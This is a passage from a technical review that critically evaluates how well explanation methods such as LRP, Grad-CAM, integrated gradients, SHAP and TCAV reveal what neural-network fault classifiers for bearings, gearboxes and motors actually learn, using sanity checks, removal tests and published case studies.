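The modified LIME replaces a frequency band in signals of one class with the same band from the other class, and produces one map for the whole data set. Its map for "normal" signals is correct, because the absence of the multiples identifies them. But the method is coarse, since each band has to cover the whole range of speeds, and it can't explain an individual signal.

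Mey and Neufeld wanted maps that highlighted features that differ between classes, omitted those that don't, and explained individual signals. They found that no method met all three conditions, and concluded that the LRP maps mostly reproduced the input with a different contrast. The plotting may partly explain the resemblance, because they showed LRP scores on a logarithmic scale, which makes weak scores more visible.

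The next test used recordings of a real electric motor with weights attached to unbalance it. The network trained on spectra was right 99.66 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for the best earlier result. An engineer would expect it to rely on the shaft frequency, which appears as a line that moves as the motor speeds up. Grad-CAM highlighted lines that move with speed. LRP mainly highlighted resonances at constant frequencies, and its maps for balanced and unbalanced recordings looked much alike. LIME marked frequencies below 500 Hz and a band near 2,000 Hz, with weaker bands in between. An engineer who used only Grad-CAM would have concluded that the network relies on the shaft frequency, but LRP alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

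With the rescaled spectra, where accuracy was about 98 percent, the results of the two methods reversed. LRP clearly highlighted the first and second multiples of the shaft frequency in unbalanced recordings, while Grad-CAM produced a map with little contrast. This was a different network, so some of the change may reflect a real difference in what it learned.

The motor recordings have no known answer to check the maps against, and the accuracies don't show which map to believe. The usual tests change the network or the input and check whether the map or the output responds as it should.

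### Randomise the weights

If a map depends on what the network learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers one block of layers at a time, starting at the output layer, until no trained weights remained. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

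When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers from the top down, the Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. With integrated gradients (IG), the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar to the original. But when the ranking took the signs of the scores into account, its correlation with the original dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

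This matters for bearings because the IAS ignores signs. Take the 167 bins of a short CWRU envelope spectrum, and suppose the four bins in the reference set have an amplitude of 10 and the other 163 have 0.1. If a method multiplies each amplitude by a random sensitivity, the four bins will hold about

$$\frac{4\times10}{4\times10+163\times0.1}\approx0.7$$

of the total relevance. A uniform map would score 0.024, so a network that has learned nothing would seem to agree with the expert at almost thirty times the chance level. Adebayo and colleagues did a similar calculation with images and found that the structure of the input dominated, especially when most of the image was empty. An envelope spectrum with a few strong peaks is that kind of input.

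LRP can have the same problem. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which a bird is still visible after several blocks of the network have been randomised. Multiplying by the input seems to cause this, at least for IG. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication and found that the maps from IG and two methods related to SHAP then changed when the weights were randomised. An engineer can compute the map with and without the multiplication, but without it the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, so they show sensitivity rather than contribution.

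For a fault classifier, the engineer would randomise the weights, compute new maps for the same recordings and score them on the same reference set. The explanation fails the test if the randomised network's maps match the expert's features about as well as the trained network's maps do. If the trained network has an IAS of 0.75 and randomised copies average 0.70, training can account for at most 0.05 of the trained network's score.

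Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the training set. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but their IG maps still showed recognisable digits, which an analyst could have taken for a sensible explanation.

A failure can come from the data as well as from the method. If an image contains a single bird, almost any map will highlight it, and a bearing recording whose only strong peaks are at BPFO poses the same difficulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed on these. The test is more informative on recordings that also contain a strong component unrelated to the label, such as a hum from a neighbouring machine that is present in every class.

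If a map fails this test, its agreement with the expert isn't evidence of anything the classifier learned. The map may still be faithful, because a random network may respond most to the loudest parts of its input, and a faithful map would show that.

### Remove the frequencies with the highest scores

Removing the parts of the input that the map scores highest should change the output more than removing the same number of parts at random. Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, ran this test on vibration and sound from a circuit breaker, a switch that interrupts current in a power grid. They recorded the breaker opening 340 times, sometimes with a spring that was too tight or too slack, or with thin oil in the damper. A network sorted the recordings into five groups, and the researchers used IG to explain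 why each recording was placed in its group.

They then set up to 30 percent of the pixels in the time-frequency images to zero, either in order of their IG scores or at random. The network's confidence changed clearly more when they chose pixels by score, which is evidence that the maps contain information about the network. However, each pixel covers a short time as well as a narrow frequency band, so the test didn't remove whole frequencies. The images also had a logarithmic scale, on which zero doesn't necessarily mean silence.

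Random removal is a weak control. Most randomly chosen parts of a signal contain little energy, so removing them barely changes the output, while IG scores tend to be high where the signal is unusual or loud. A stricter control is to remove the loudest frequencies without using the map. If this changes the output as much as removing the parts with the highest IG scores, the engineer has learned nothing from the map that wasn't already visible in the spectrum.

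Vielhaben and colleagues set frequencies in recordings of spoken digits to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and plotted the network's probability for the correct digit as they removed more. The area under this curve was 0.28 for LRP, 0.32 for IG and 0.59 for the plain gradient, where a lower value means that the method ranked the important frequencies higher. They warn that the probability may fall partly because the altered recordings contain artefacts absent from the training data. They consider the start of the curve, where little has been removed, the most trustworthy part.

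Poolpol and colleagues found that such artefacts can badly distort the result. They removed patches from breast MRI scans in four ways and averaged the classifier's confidence over the course of the removal, so a lower value is again better. When they painted the patches black, with a value far outside the range of any real scan, the explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as random removal at 0.355. When they excluded the patches from the network's internal calculations, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512. The black patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they were, which hid any difference between important and unimportant regions.

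The order of the two best methods also depended on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformer networks, came first with black patches, and Grad-CAM came first with white ones. Even with the same replacement, the order could change depending on whether Poolpol and colleagues counted the whole removal or only its first 30 percent. They studied a single network, which classified only 57 percent of the test scans correctly, so their rankings may not hold elsewhere. But their result is a good reason not to trust a removal test that uses only one replacement.

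Setting a frequency band to exactly zero is like blacking out a patch of an image, and it leaves a gap in the noise that no real machine would produce. An engineer could instead fill the band with noise at the level of the neighbouring frequencies, or with the same band from a healthy recording at the same speed. Ideally, they would try both and report both results.

The choice of replacement also matters when LIME or SHAP computes the map. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) applies LIME and SHAP to a network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last. On its removal test, where higher is better, LIME scored 0.835 when it replaced data with zeros and 0.560 when it used random noise. SHAP scored 0.800 with zeros and 0.581 with noise. The test also appears to remove data by setting it to zero, so it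 may favour explanations that do the same.

### Compare methods and retrained networks

*LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied four explanation methods to a network that identifies 19 kinds of aircraft fault from 15 sensor channels, and listed the five sensors each method scored highest for each fault. Three sensors appeared on all four lists for oil cooler faults, but none did for two kinds of fault in the engine's intake. Four random lists of five would share 0.19 sensors on average, so three shared sensors is far more than expected by chance, but a single shared sensor is only weak evidence that the methods agree.

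The methods also placed the evidence at different times in the flight. For cylinder cracks, the method that hides stretches of the recording placed it between 12 and 22 percent of the way through, while the plain gradient placed it between 41 and 90 percent.

When methods disagree, either at least one map is wrong or the maps measure different things, for instance because they use different baselines. Agreement is harder to interpret. A battery current sensor scored highly for all 19 faults, which Wei and colleagues take to mean that current is a central indicator of engine health. The same result could arise if the methods all respond to a channel that varies a lot. IG and LRP also give identical maps for a purely linear network, so they may agree only because they do the same calculation.

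Wei and colleagues also added noise to recordings and found that the maps became more diffuse as the network's confidence fell, in one case from 0.854 to 0.339. They take this as support for a causal link between the maps and the decision. But noise spreads out the signal too, so a map that merely copied the signal would also become more diffuse.

Retraining the network from different random starting weights tests whether the agreement depends on one particular training run. If a network has an IAS of 0.6 and five retrained copies with the same accuracy range from 0.1 to 0.7, the engineer can't claim that this design learns the fault frequency from these data. Each map may still be faithful to its own network, because the copies may have learned different cues.

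A map that only reproduces the signal passes the retraining test perfectly, because the recording is the same every time. It would also do well on the stability score of Solís-Martín and colleagues, which checks whether similar inputs get similar maps by correlating the distances among inputs with the distances among their maps. Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.653, but an exact copy of the input would score 1. Retraining and stability tests can therefore expose an unreliable map, but they count in a map's favour only alongside the random-weights test.

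Running a method twice on the same recording gives an idea of how much its maps vary, which an engineer should know before comparing networks. With three of the five replacements that Solís-Martín and colleagues tried, LIME and SHAP almost never produced exactly the same map twice.

### Why a map alone can't settle the question

Better explanation methods wouldn't entirely remove the need for these tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that is complete and linear, as IG and SHAP are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, a feature's score depends only on its own term.

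Suppose $p$ is the strength of the modulation at BPFO, which is 1 in the recording and 0 in the baseline, and nothing else differs. By completeness, the score for $p$ must be $f(1)-f(0)$. Here are four possible networks:

| How the output depends on $p$ | Score for $p$ | Effect of slightly more modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 3 | 3 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 3 by $p=0.5$, then stays level | 3 | No effect |
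| Rises from 0 to 4 by $p=0.8$, then falls to 3 at $p=1$ and keeps falling | 3 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 2 by $p=0.5$, then falls to 0 at $p=1$ and keeps falling | 0 | Output falls |

A score of 3 fits all three possible effects, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the network ignores the modulation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any behaviour near the recording and any score, some network has both. Someone who has only the score must decide, for example, whether the output is sensitive to small changes in the feature. The theorem concerns the worst case over all the networks being considered:

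$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when the correct answer is no. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the question is about. The family of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the recording with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, but most methods give the right answer for them. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes, but it doesn't show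 what would happen if the modulation disappeared.

A worst case over all possible networks might be rare among trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing on either test. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, which rarely matter much individually, so the results may apply less to a group of harmonics in a bearing spectrum, although the theorem does extend to groups.

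The theorem need not apply to the question about bearings if the engineer asks only how the output changes when the modulation at BPFO disappears completely, and uses the recording without that modulation as the baseline for IG. But the engineer can get the total drop in output without IG, by running the classifier on both recordings and subtracting one output from the other. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of deciding precisely what to ask and then querying the model repeatedly.

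### Change the signal and watch the output

The published experiments come close to this approach. Mey and Neufeld swapped frequency bands between classes, and Vielhaben and colleagues changed their network's answers by adding noise. Neither experiment separates the rate of the impacts from the frequency at which the structure rings. The three edits described below would, but they are proposals based on the standard signal model, not procedures taken from these studies.

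**Delete the modulation but keep the energy.** The engineer splits the signal into its envelope $e(t)$ and the oscillation $\cos\theta(t)$, removes BPFO and its multiples from the envelope to get $e'(t)$, and puts the signal back together:

$$x'(t)=g\,e'(t)\cos\theta(t)$$

The factor $g$ restores the lost energy. In the simulated fault without noise, the constant part of the envelope holds only 24 percent of the energy, so removing all the modulation requires a $g$ of $\sqrt{1/0.24}$, or about 2. Without $g$, a classifier that measures only energy would also lower its fault score, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the classifier used BPFO. In a real recording, the engineer should confine the edit to the carrier band so that it doesn't amplify everything else. The engineer also has to compute the envelope spectrum of the edited signal, because the ringing restarts at each impact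 and the resulting breaks in $\theta(t)$ can bring back some of the peak at BPFO.

**Add simulated impacts to a healthy recording.** If $x_0(t)$ is the healthy recording and $h(t)$ the ringing after one impact, the new signal is

$$y(t)=x_0(t)+A\sum_k h(t-t_k)$$

The impact times $t_k$ repeat at BPFO, with about one percent random variation for slip. The carrier frequency and the strength $A$ should come from recordings of the same machine with a fault. As a control, the engineer adds the same number of impacts at irregular times, adjusted to have the same energy. A CWRU segment of 2,000 samples contains about 18 impacts, so random timing typically still leaves about a quarter ($1/\sqrt{18}$) of the regular amplitude at BPFO. It is therefore better to generate many random sequences and use those with the lowest amplitude at BPFO.

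To change the impact rate without changing the carrier frequency, the engineer can add simulated impacts with a different spacing. Playing the recording more slowly would change both. Slowing 110 impacts per second to 90 would also lower the carrier from 3,900 to about 3,190 Hz. With simulated impacts, 90 per second is 18 percent fewer than 110, so each needs about 11 percent more amplitude to keep the added energy the same.

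The table gives the expected results for two extreme classifiers, one that uses the fault frequency and one that uses only the energy near the carrier. The made-up rate of 94 Hz applies to the CWRU bearing at 30 revolutions per second.

| Edit | Classifier that uses the fault frequency | Classifier that uses carrier energy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the modulation at BPFO, keep the energy | Outer-ring score falls | No change |
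| Add impacts at BPFO to a healthy recording | Outer-ring score rises | Fault score rises |
| Add the same impacts at irregular times | Outer-ring score rises much less | Fault score rises just as much |
| Shift the impacts from BPFO to 94 Hz | Outer-ring score falls | No change |
| Shift the impacts from BPFO to BPFI | Label changes to inner-ring fault | No change |
| Keep the impacts at BPFO, move the carrier | No change | Fault score falls |

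Adding regular impacts to a healthy recording, the most obvious demonstration, can't by itself distinguish these classifiers because both would report a fault. Adding irregular impacts makes it possible to tell them apart, and also helps identify a classifier that responds to sharp bursts regardless of their rate.

Real classifiers will often fall between the two extremes, so the engineer should report how far the score moves as well as whether the label changes. It is better to use the score before it is converted to a probability, because a large change in that score can barely move a probability that is already 0.999. Sweeping the impact rate from 80 to 180 Hz gives more information than a single shift. A classifier that uses the fault frequencies of the CWRU bearing should have its highest outer-ring score near 107.5 Hz and its highest inner-ring score near 162.5 Hz. With short segments,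 these peaks will be several hertz wide.

Like removing frequencies, these edits can produce artefacts. One check is to delete modulation at 94 Hz in the same way, which should barely change the classifier's output. Another is to run the edits on two simple rules whose cues are known. The MathWorks rule compares the envelope spectrum at BPFI and BPFO, so it should respond like the first classifier in the table. A threshold on the energy in the carrier band should respond like the second. If either rule responds differently, the edit needs fixing before being used on a neural network.

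The engineer can then use the results to test the relevance maps. If the maps are faithful, deleting the modulation at BPFO and its multiples should generally lower the outer-ring score more in recordings with more positive relevance at those frequencies. If the relevance and the drop in score are unrelated, the engineer should rely on the measured drop, not the maps.

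## What published comparisons have found

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* introduced the IAS and the ISNR and used them to compare three networks. It also checked whether the network that agreed best with the expert did best on new data. All the recordings came from Paderborn, and the only fault was a damaged outer ring. The networks learned to separate healthy bearings from artificially damaged ones at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They were then tested on detecting real damage, first at the same speed and then at 900 revolutions per minute.

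### Three networks and a threshold rule

Each network takes a segment of 16,000 samples. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same filters throughout the signal. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the signal in order and keeps a running memory of earlier samples. A fully connected network (FCN) has a separate weight for every position in the segment. The paper compared the networks with its threshold rule for envelope energy at BPFO.

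The training set contained 10,950 segments, 52 percent of them from six bearings with artificial damage. The first test used 4,059 segments with real damage, from five other bearings, alongside healthy ones. The second test used 3,070 segments, 45 percent of them faulty. In the table, precision is the share of a classifier's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty segments it detected.

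| Classifier | Training data: precision | Recall | Real damage, 1,500 rpm: precision | Recall | Real damage, 900 rpm: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| FCN | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| Threshold rule | 0.949 | 0.815 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.844 |

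The two networks performed almost identically on the training data. On real damage, the CNN still found 96 percent of the faults, but the FCN found only 64 percent. At 900 revolutions per minute, even the CNN missed more than 40 percent of the faults, and the FCN barely distinguished faulty segments from healthy ones. It flagged 46 percent of the faulty segments and, judging by its precision, about 40 percent of the healthy ones.

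At the new speed, the threshold rule performed about as well as the CNN, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.74 against 0.73. However, the rule's threshold was chosen separately for each data set to maximize F1. The rule also used the current shaft speed to locate BPFO, whereas the networks received only the vibration signal.

The high precision of the CNN and the LSTM is less impressive than it looks, because both networks had trained on every healthy bearing used in the two tests. Precision depends on how a classifier treats healthy recordings, and the Paderborn collection has only six healthy bearings. Each supplies at most 960 segments at 1,500 revolutions per minute, so the roughly 5,300 healthy segments in the training set must have come from all six.

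### Agreement and performance in the same order

All three networks agreed much better with the expert on faults that the threshold rule could detect than on faults it missed. For the undetectable faults, the IAS was low and the ISNR negative, and the paper concludes that the networks use other features to recognize them. That is plausible, because a faint BPFO peak gives a network little information. But the scores add little support, because maps that merely followed the envelope spectrum would show the same gap.

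On the detectable faults, the CNN agreed most closely with the expert, followed by the LSTM and then the FCN. Ranking the networks by recall on real damage gives the same order. The paper concludes from this that networks closer to expert reasoning perform better on real faults. But two rankings of three networks would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Using four explanation methods adds little, because they all explain the same three networks. With five networks, a complete match would happen by chance only one time in 120.

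An engineer could also have predicted the order without any maps, from the F1 scores on the training data. These are 0.995 for the CNN, 0.994 for the LSTM and 0.988 for the FCN. The first two barely differ, but the FCN was already the weakest before it was tested on real damage.

Another possible explanation is the difference between the network designs. An FCN has to learn separately what an impact looks like at each position in the segment, which could both blur its maps and make it fail on unfamiliar damage. Agreement and performance would then be correlated only because both depend on the design, so agreement scores might not help in choosing between two CNNs.

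At 900 revolutions per minute, agreement was low for all three networks, though clearly higher for the CNN and the LSTM than for the FCN. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* links this difference to the high precision of the CNN and the LSTM. The link arises partly because the paper scored each network on segments that the network itself had labelled as faulty. If the paper drew these segments at random, about 103 of the FCN's 200 were actually healthy, compared with about one of the CNN's. Healthy bearings have no fault peak at BPFO, so the FCN would score lower even if it used the same cue as the CNN.

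Relying on the fault frequency may not help at a new speed. When the shaft slows from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, BPFO falls from 76.4 to 45.8 Hz. A network that had learned to detect 76 impacts per second would miss the slower impacts, while one that had learned the housing's resonance could still detect them because the resonant frequency doesn't change with speed. The CNN's drop in recall is therefore at least as consistent with relying on BPFO at the training speed as with ignoring BPFO. Testing the CNN on simulated impacts at different rates could distinguish these explanations.

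### Testing the repetition rate with simulated signals

In a companion study, Decker and colleagues tested whether a network's output responds to a concept, meaning a characteristic of the input that a person can name. This test doesn't use relevance maps. For an image classifier, it can show whether more stripes would increase the network's confidence that an image shows a zebra. For an outer-ring fault, the concept was "ringing that restarts at BPFO".

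To define the concept, they simulated signals with the standard impact model. In the positive examples, the impacts repeat at BPFO while the carrier frequency, strength, decay and noise vary. In the negative examples, the repetition rate varies as well. They ran both sets through the trained network, recorded the activity $h$ of the last layer before the output, and trained a linear classifier on $h$ to tell the two sets apart. The direction $v$ that points from the negative to the positive examples is the concept activation vector.

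For a real recording $x$ and the score $F_c$ of its correct label, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$S(x)=\nabla_hF_c(x)\cdot v$$

If $S$ is positive, slightly more of the concept would raise the score. The reported result, called the TCAV score, is the share of recordings with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\#\{x:\ S(x)>0\}}{\#\{x\}}$$

Decker and colleagues used 100 recordings for each combination of shaft speed and fault type. They repeated the calculation with ten different pairs of simulated sets and averaged the results.

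The best feature of this design is its negative examples, a control that an envelope map lacks. The positive and negative examples both contain ringing and differ only in its repetition rate, so the vector shouldn't point towards ringing in general.

The TCAV score counts only signs, so a network that barely responds to the concept can score as high as one that depends on it. The score can also be coarser than it seems. If only a weighted sum separates the chosen layer from the output, the gradient is the same for every recording, so each repetition gives either 0 or 100 percent. An average of 80 percent would then mean that eight of the ten repetitions came out positive.

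#### Why only two networks qualified

The method requires that a linear classifier can separate the two simulated sets. Otherwise, the vector doesn't represent the concept and the score is meaningless. Of the five designs, only DenseNet and ResNet met this condition on every data set, while LeNet, AlexNet and a vision transformer each failed on at least one. DenseNet and ResNet both have connections that skip layers, which Decker and colleagues suspect helps.

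Those three still labelled the CWRU recordings with high accuracy. On the Paderborn data, DenseNet and ResNet tended to do worse than some of the networks that failed the condition. Decker and colleagues conclude that a network can perform well without separating the concept in this way. The networks that failed the condition might still use BPFO. They could represent the repetition rate in a form that no linear classifier can extract, or the simulated signals might be too unlike real recordings to produce the usual activity.

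#### High scores on CWRU, low scores on artificial Paderborn damage

On the CWRU data, DenseNet scored higher than ResNet at every speed, for both fault types and with both segment lengths, although their accuracy was almost the same. Decker and colleagues would therefore choose DenseNet for a real machine. This is sensible, but they didn't test either network on another machine to see whether DenseNet works better there.

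By contrast, most scores for the networks trained on artificial Paderborn damage were around 50 percent or well below it. A score below 50 percent means that, for most recordings, more ringing at the correct rate would have lowered the network's output for the correct label. These networks could distinguish the correct repetition rate from others but seem to have used something else to label the recordings.

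This result is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which a CNN trained on artificial Paderborn damage agreed well with the expert's frequencies. Both results may be right, because the networks differ and the second study added inner-ring faults and a second speed. But the two methods would also disagree about a network that responds mainly to the energy of the ringing, because the envelope map would show strong relevance at BPFO while the concept test would show no consistent preference for it. Running both methods on one network would show which explanation is correct.

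With real damage, DenseNet's score for outer-ring faults was about 80 percent at both speeds, and its score for inner-ring faults was much lower. It also recognized a larger share of outer-ring segments (1,013 of 1,136, or 89 percent) than of inner-ring segments (772 of 1,289, or 60 percent). Decker and colleagues suggest that the network neglects the expert's sign when it evaluates inner-ring faults.

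With only two fault types, though, the orders would match by chance half the time. The simulated concept also imitates an inner-ring fault less well, because its impacts all have the same strength and so don't produce the sidebands of a real one. This may partly explain the low score. The comparison still helps an engineer by identifying the fault type on which to check the network first.

### Matches judged by eye

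Much of the other published work presents a few maps and describes how well they fit the theory. Grezmak, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Convolutional Neural Network for Gearbox Fault Diagnosis*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain a network that recognizes gearbox faults. Grezmak, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network through Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Machine Fault Diagnosis*, trained a network on time-frequency images of vibration from an induction motor and described the patterns LRP highlighted as intuitive, and as consistent when they retrained the network.

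"Intuitive" is a reader's judgement, not a measure of agreement. Maps that only copy the input would stay consistent when the network is retrained, but Grezmak and colleagues found less consistency when they used raw signals or Fourier coefficients as the input. At least for those inputs, the maps must have depended on what each network had learned.

Four later studies allow a closer comparison. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022) trained networks on simulated faults and explained how the networks labelled real faults. Chen and colleagues tested CS-SHAP on CWRU bearings and on a gearbox. *Multi-Wavelet Fusion Transformer with Token-to-Spectrum Traceback* reports overlap with the expected fault bands. In *Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring*, Medapati (2026) explained networks that monitor the bearings of an electric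 motor.

| Study | How it judged agreement | What it explained | How it divided the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brito and colleagues | By eye | One recording per class, eight in all | Simulated faults for training, real faults for testing |
| Chen and colleagues (CS-SHAP) | By eye | One segment per class, eight in all | Random 70/30 split of 119 (CWRU) or 76 (gearbox) segments per class |
| *Multi-Wavelet Fusion Transformer* | IoU and coverage | Averages over three training runs | 70/20/10 split of segments, same class proportions in each part |
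| Medapati | Share of relevance per sensor direction | Averages at each of ten shaft speeds | Each of 57 speeds tested on a network trained on the others |

#### Simulated faults for training

Brito and colleagues started from recordings of a machine in normal condition and added the signs of each fault that an engineer would look for. They represented imbalance as a sine wave at the shaft frequency, misalignment as sine waves at one, two and three times that frequency, and bearing faults as bursts of ringing repeated at BPFO or BPFI. They trained networks on the spectra of 5,250 such signals in seven classes, then tested them on real faults. Average accuracy was 98.1 percent on a bearing run until it failed, 92.5 percent on a gearbox, and 95.5 percent on a test rig with imbalance, misalignment or looseness.

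Brito and colleagues trained these networks on simulated faults only, so the main differences between the classes were the ones they had added. A match with the expert's frequencies is therefore less surprising than it would be for a network trained on real recordings. The networks' accuracy on real faults is stronger evidence, because it shows that the patterns they learned from simulated faults also occur in real damage.

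On the test rig, the Grad-CAM maps fit the theory well. They highlighted the shaft frequency for imbalance, twice that frequency for misalignment, and several multiples, especially the third, for looseness. The networks' mistakes are a partial check on the maps. The networks labelled 86 of 1,260 misaligned recordings as loose, which Brito and colleagues attribute to the multiples that the two faults share. But they also labelled 77 loose recordings as unbalanced and only five as misaligned, which shared second and third multiples can't explain.

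The bearing result is weaker. BPFO was 236.4 Hz, but the map of the faulty bearing highlighted the carrier band, a region of high frequencies where the impacts make the structure resonate. This band doesn't identify which bearing ring is damaged, but Brito and colleagues describe its frequencies as the ones associated with BPFO and conclude that the map corresponds to an expert's analysis.

The networks' labels are better evidence of whether they used the repetition rate. On average over ten runs, the networks labelled none of the 453 outer-ring recordings "inner-ring fault", although that label was available. The method's designer can choose any carrier frequency for the simulated impacts. If the simulated inner-ring and outer-ring faults had the same carrier frequency, the networks could hardly have separated them without using the spacing of the peaks, which depends on BPFO or BPFI.

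#### Expected frequencies taken from the recordings

Chen and colleagues used CWRU recordings of a healthy bearing and of bearings with inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults. Their network labelled every test segment correctly on both the CWRU and gearbox data. The CWRU test was easy, because a ten-second recording contains only 60 non-overlapping segments of 2,000 samples. If each class came from a single recording, its 119 segments must overlap by about half, so many test segments shared samples with training segments.

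For the outer-ring fault, the CS-SHAP map, which scores carrier and modulation together, was more precise than the envelope map. The recording contains ringing at about 2.87 kHz and at 3.4 kHz, both restarting at BPFO. The envelope map showed high relevance at BPFO but couldn't show which ringing mattered. The CS-SHAP map gave more relevance to the ringing at 3.4 kHz.

Chen and colleagues decided what a correct map should show by identifying the strongest components in the same recordings they were going to explain. Some of these components lie at the computed BPFO or BPFI, but others are peaks that happened to be there. A map that copied the recording would contain all of them and look like a perfect explanation.

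Chen and colleagues applied the same standard when they compared networks. A ResNet and a transformer both gave one outer-ring segment a probability of 100 percent. The ResNet's map showed both carriers clearly, while the transformer's clearly showed only the one at 3.4 kHz. They call the ResNet's map reasonable because it resembles the segment's spectrum. But the networks may rely on different parts of the signal, in which case both maps could be correct.

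The gearbox segments were too short for part of the comparison. The larger gear turned 7.683 times a second, and several of the expected signs of wear, pitting and cracks involve modulation at this rate. Each segment covers only about one and a quarter turns, and the frequency bins are 6 Hz apart, so this modulation falls into the first bin above zero, along with almost any other slow change in the signal. High relevance in that bin therefore can't show that the network relied on the once-per-turn modulation.

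### Scores too coarse to identify the fault

*Multi-Wavelet Fusion Transformer* measured agreement instead of judging it by eye. It used the CWRU data and recordings of real pitting and cracks from the authors' own test rig. The average IoU was 0.80 and the average coverage was 0.92. These values imply that the highlighted area was only about 7 percent larger than the expected bands and that roughly 86 percent of it lay inside them. A random map would have to highlight 92 percent of the image to reach the same coverage, so chance can't explain the result unless the bands fill most of the image.

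But such a map can't show which fault the network recognized. If each patch spans 375 Hz, the lowest row contains the first three multiples of BPFO and the first two of BPFI. A network that confused outer-race and inner-race faults would get nearly the same overlap score.

The paper also reports that the network's performance fell quickly when the highest-scoring regions were removed from the images, and that its confidence rose quickly when those regions were added back to an empty image. The paper concludes that these regions drive the decision. These results are reasonable evidence that the network uses something in the regions, but each region is large enough to contain many frequencies besides the fault frequency.

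Medapati's thesis uses four years of recordings from a motor test rig at the engineering company ABB, made with a sensor that measures vibration in three directions. SHAP scores for a network trained on spectra show how much each direction contributed. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the shares were 39, 25 and 36 percent. Medapati concludes that the network's decision rests on "bearing fault spectral signatures" and not on an effect of speed. The shares can't support this because they aren't broken down by frequency, and a network could draw on all three directions equally whichever frequencies it used.

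The network also received the shaft speed as a separate input, and this input got almost no relevance. Medapati takes this as evidence that the network didn't use speed as a shortcut. The evidence is weak, because the network could also infer the speed from the vibration, which contains peaks at the shaft frequency and its multiples.

### Training a network to predict the fault frequency

Chen and colleagues' 2026 framework for physically verifiable diagnosis trains a network to output a fault frequency in hertz as well as a label, so that engineers can check the frequency against theory. The average error was about 6 Hz on segments of 1,024 samples.

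In CWRU recordings made at one speed, each type of fault has a single fault frequency, so a network can infer the frequency from the fault label instead of measuring it. Chen and colleagues therefore left the CWRU data out of the frequency test and used Paderborn recordings and a collection from Jiangnan University with three shaft speeds.

To discourage the same shortcut on those data, they stretched or compressed half of the training segments in time, by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, and adjusted the correct frequency to match. But this also shifts the carrier frequency of the ringing by the same proportion, so the network could estimate the factor from the carrier frequency and apply it to the usual frequency for that label, without timing the impacts.

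The Paderborn segments last 16 milliseconds, and outer-ring impacts come about 13 milliseconds apart, so most segments contain only one impact, which is too few to measure an interval. On the Jiangnan recordings, the predictions were about 1.5 times as accurate as assigning every recording the best constant value for its class, a modest improvement for a network that is supposed to measure the frequency.

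The predicted frequency also helped find mistakes. In random pairs of one wrongly and one correctly labelled segment, the wrongly labelled one deviated more from theory 97.0 percent of the time in one collection and 87.1 percent in the other. The network's ordinary confidence distinguished the two more often, in 98.3 and 96.9 percent of pairs. Chen and colleagues recommend using the deviation alongside confidence, because it still separated right from wrong labels among the most confident predictions.

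Even a perfect frequency prediction would show only that information about the fault frequency is available in the network, not that the label depends on it. The network computes the two outputs separately from shared features. When Chen and colleagues fed random numbers to the part that predicts the frequency, its predictions became useless, but the labels stayed largely correct.

### Maps that highlight something else

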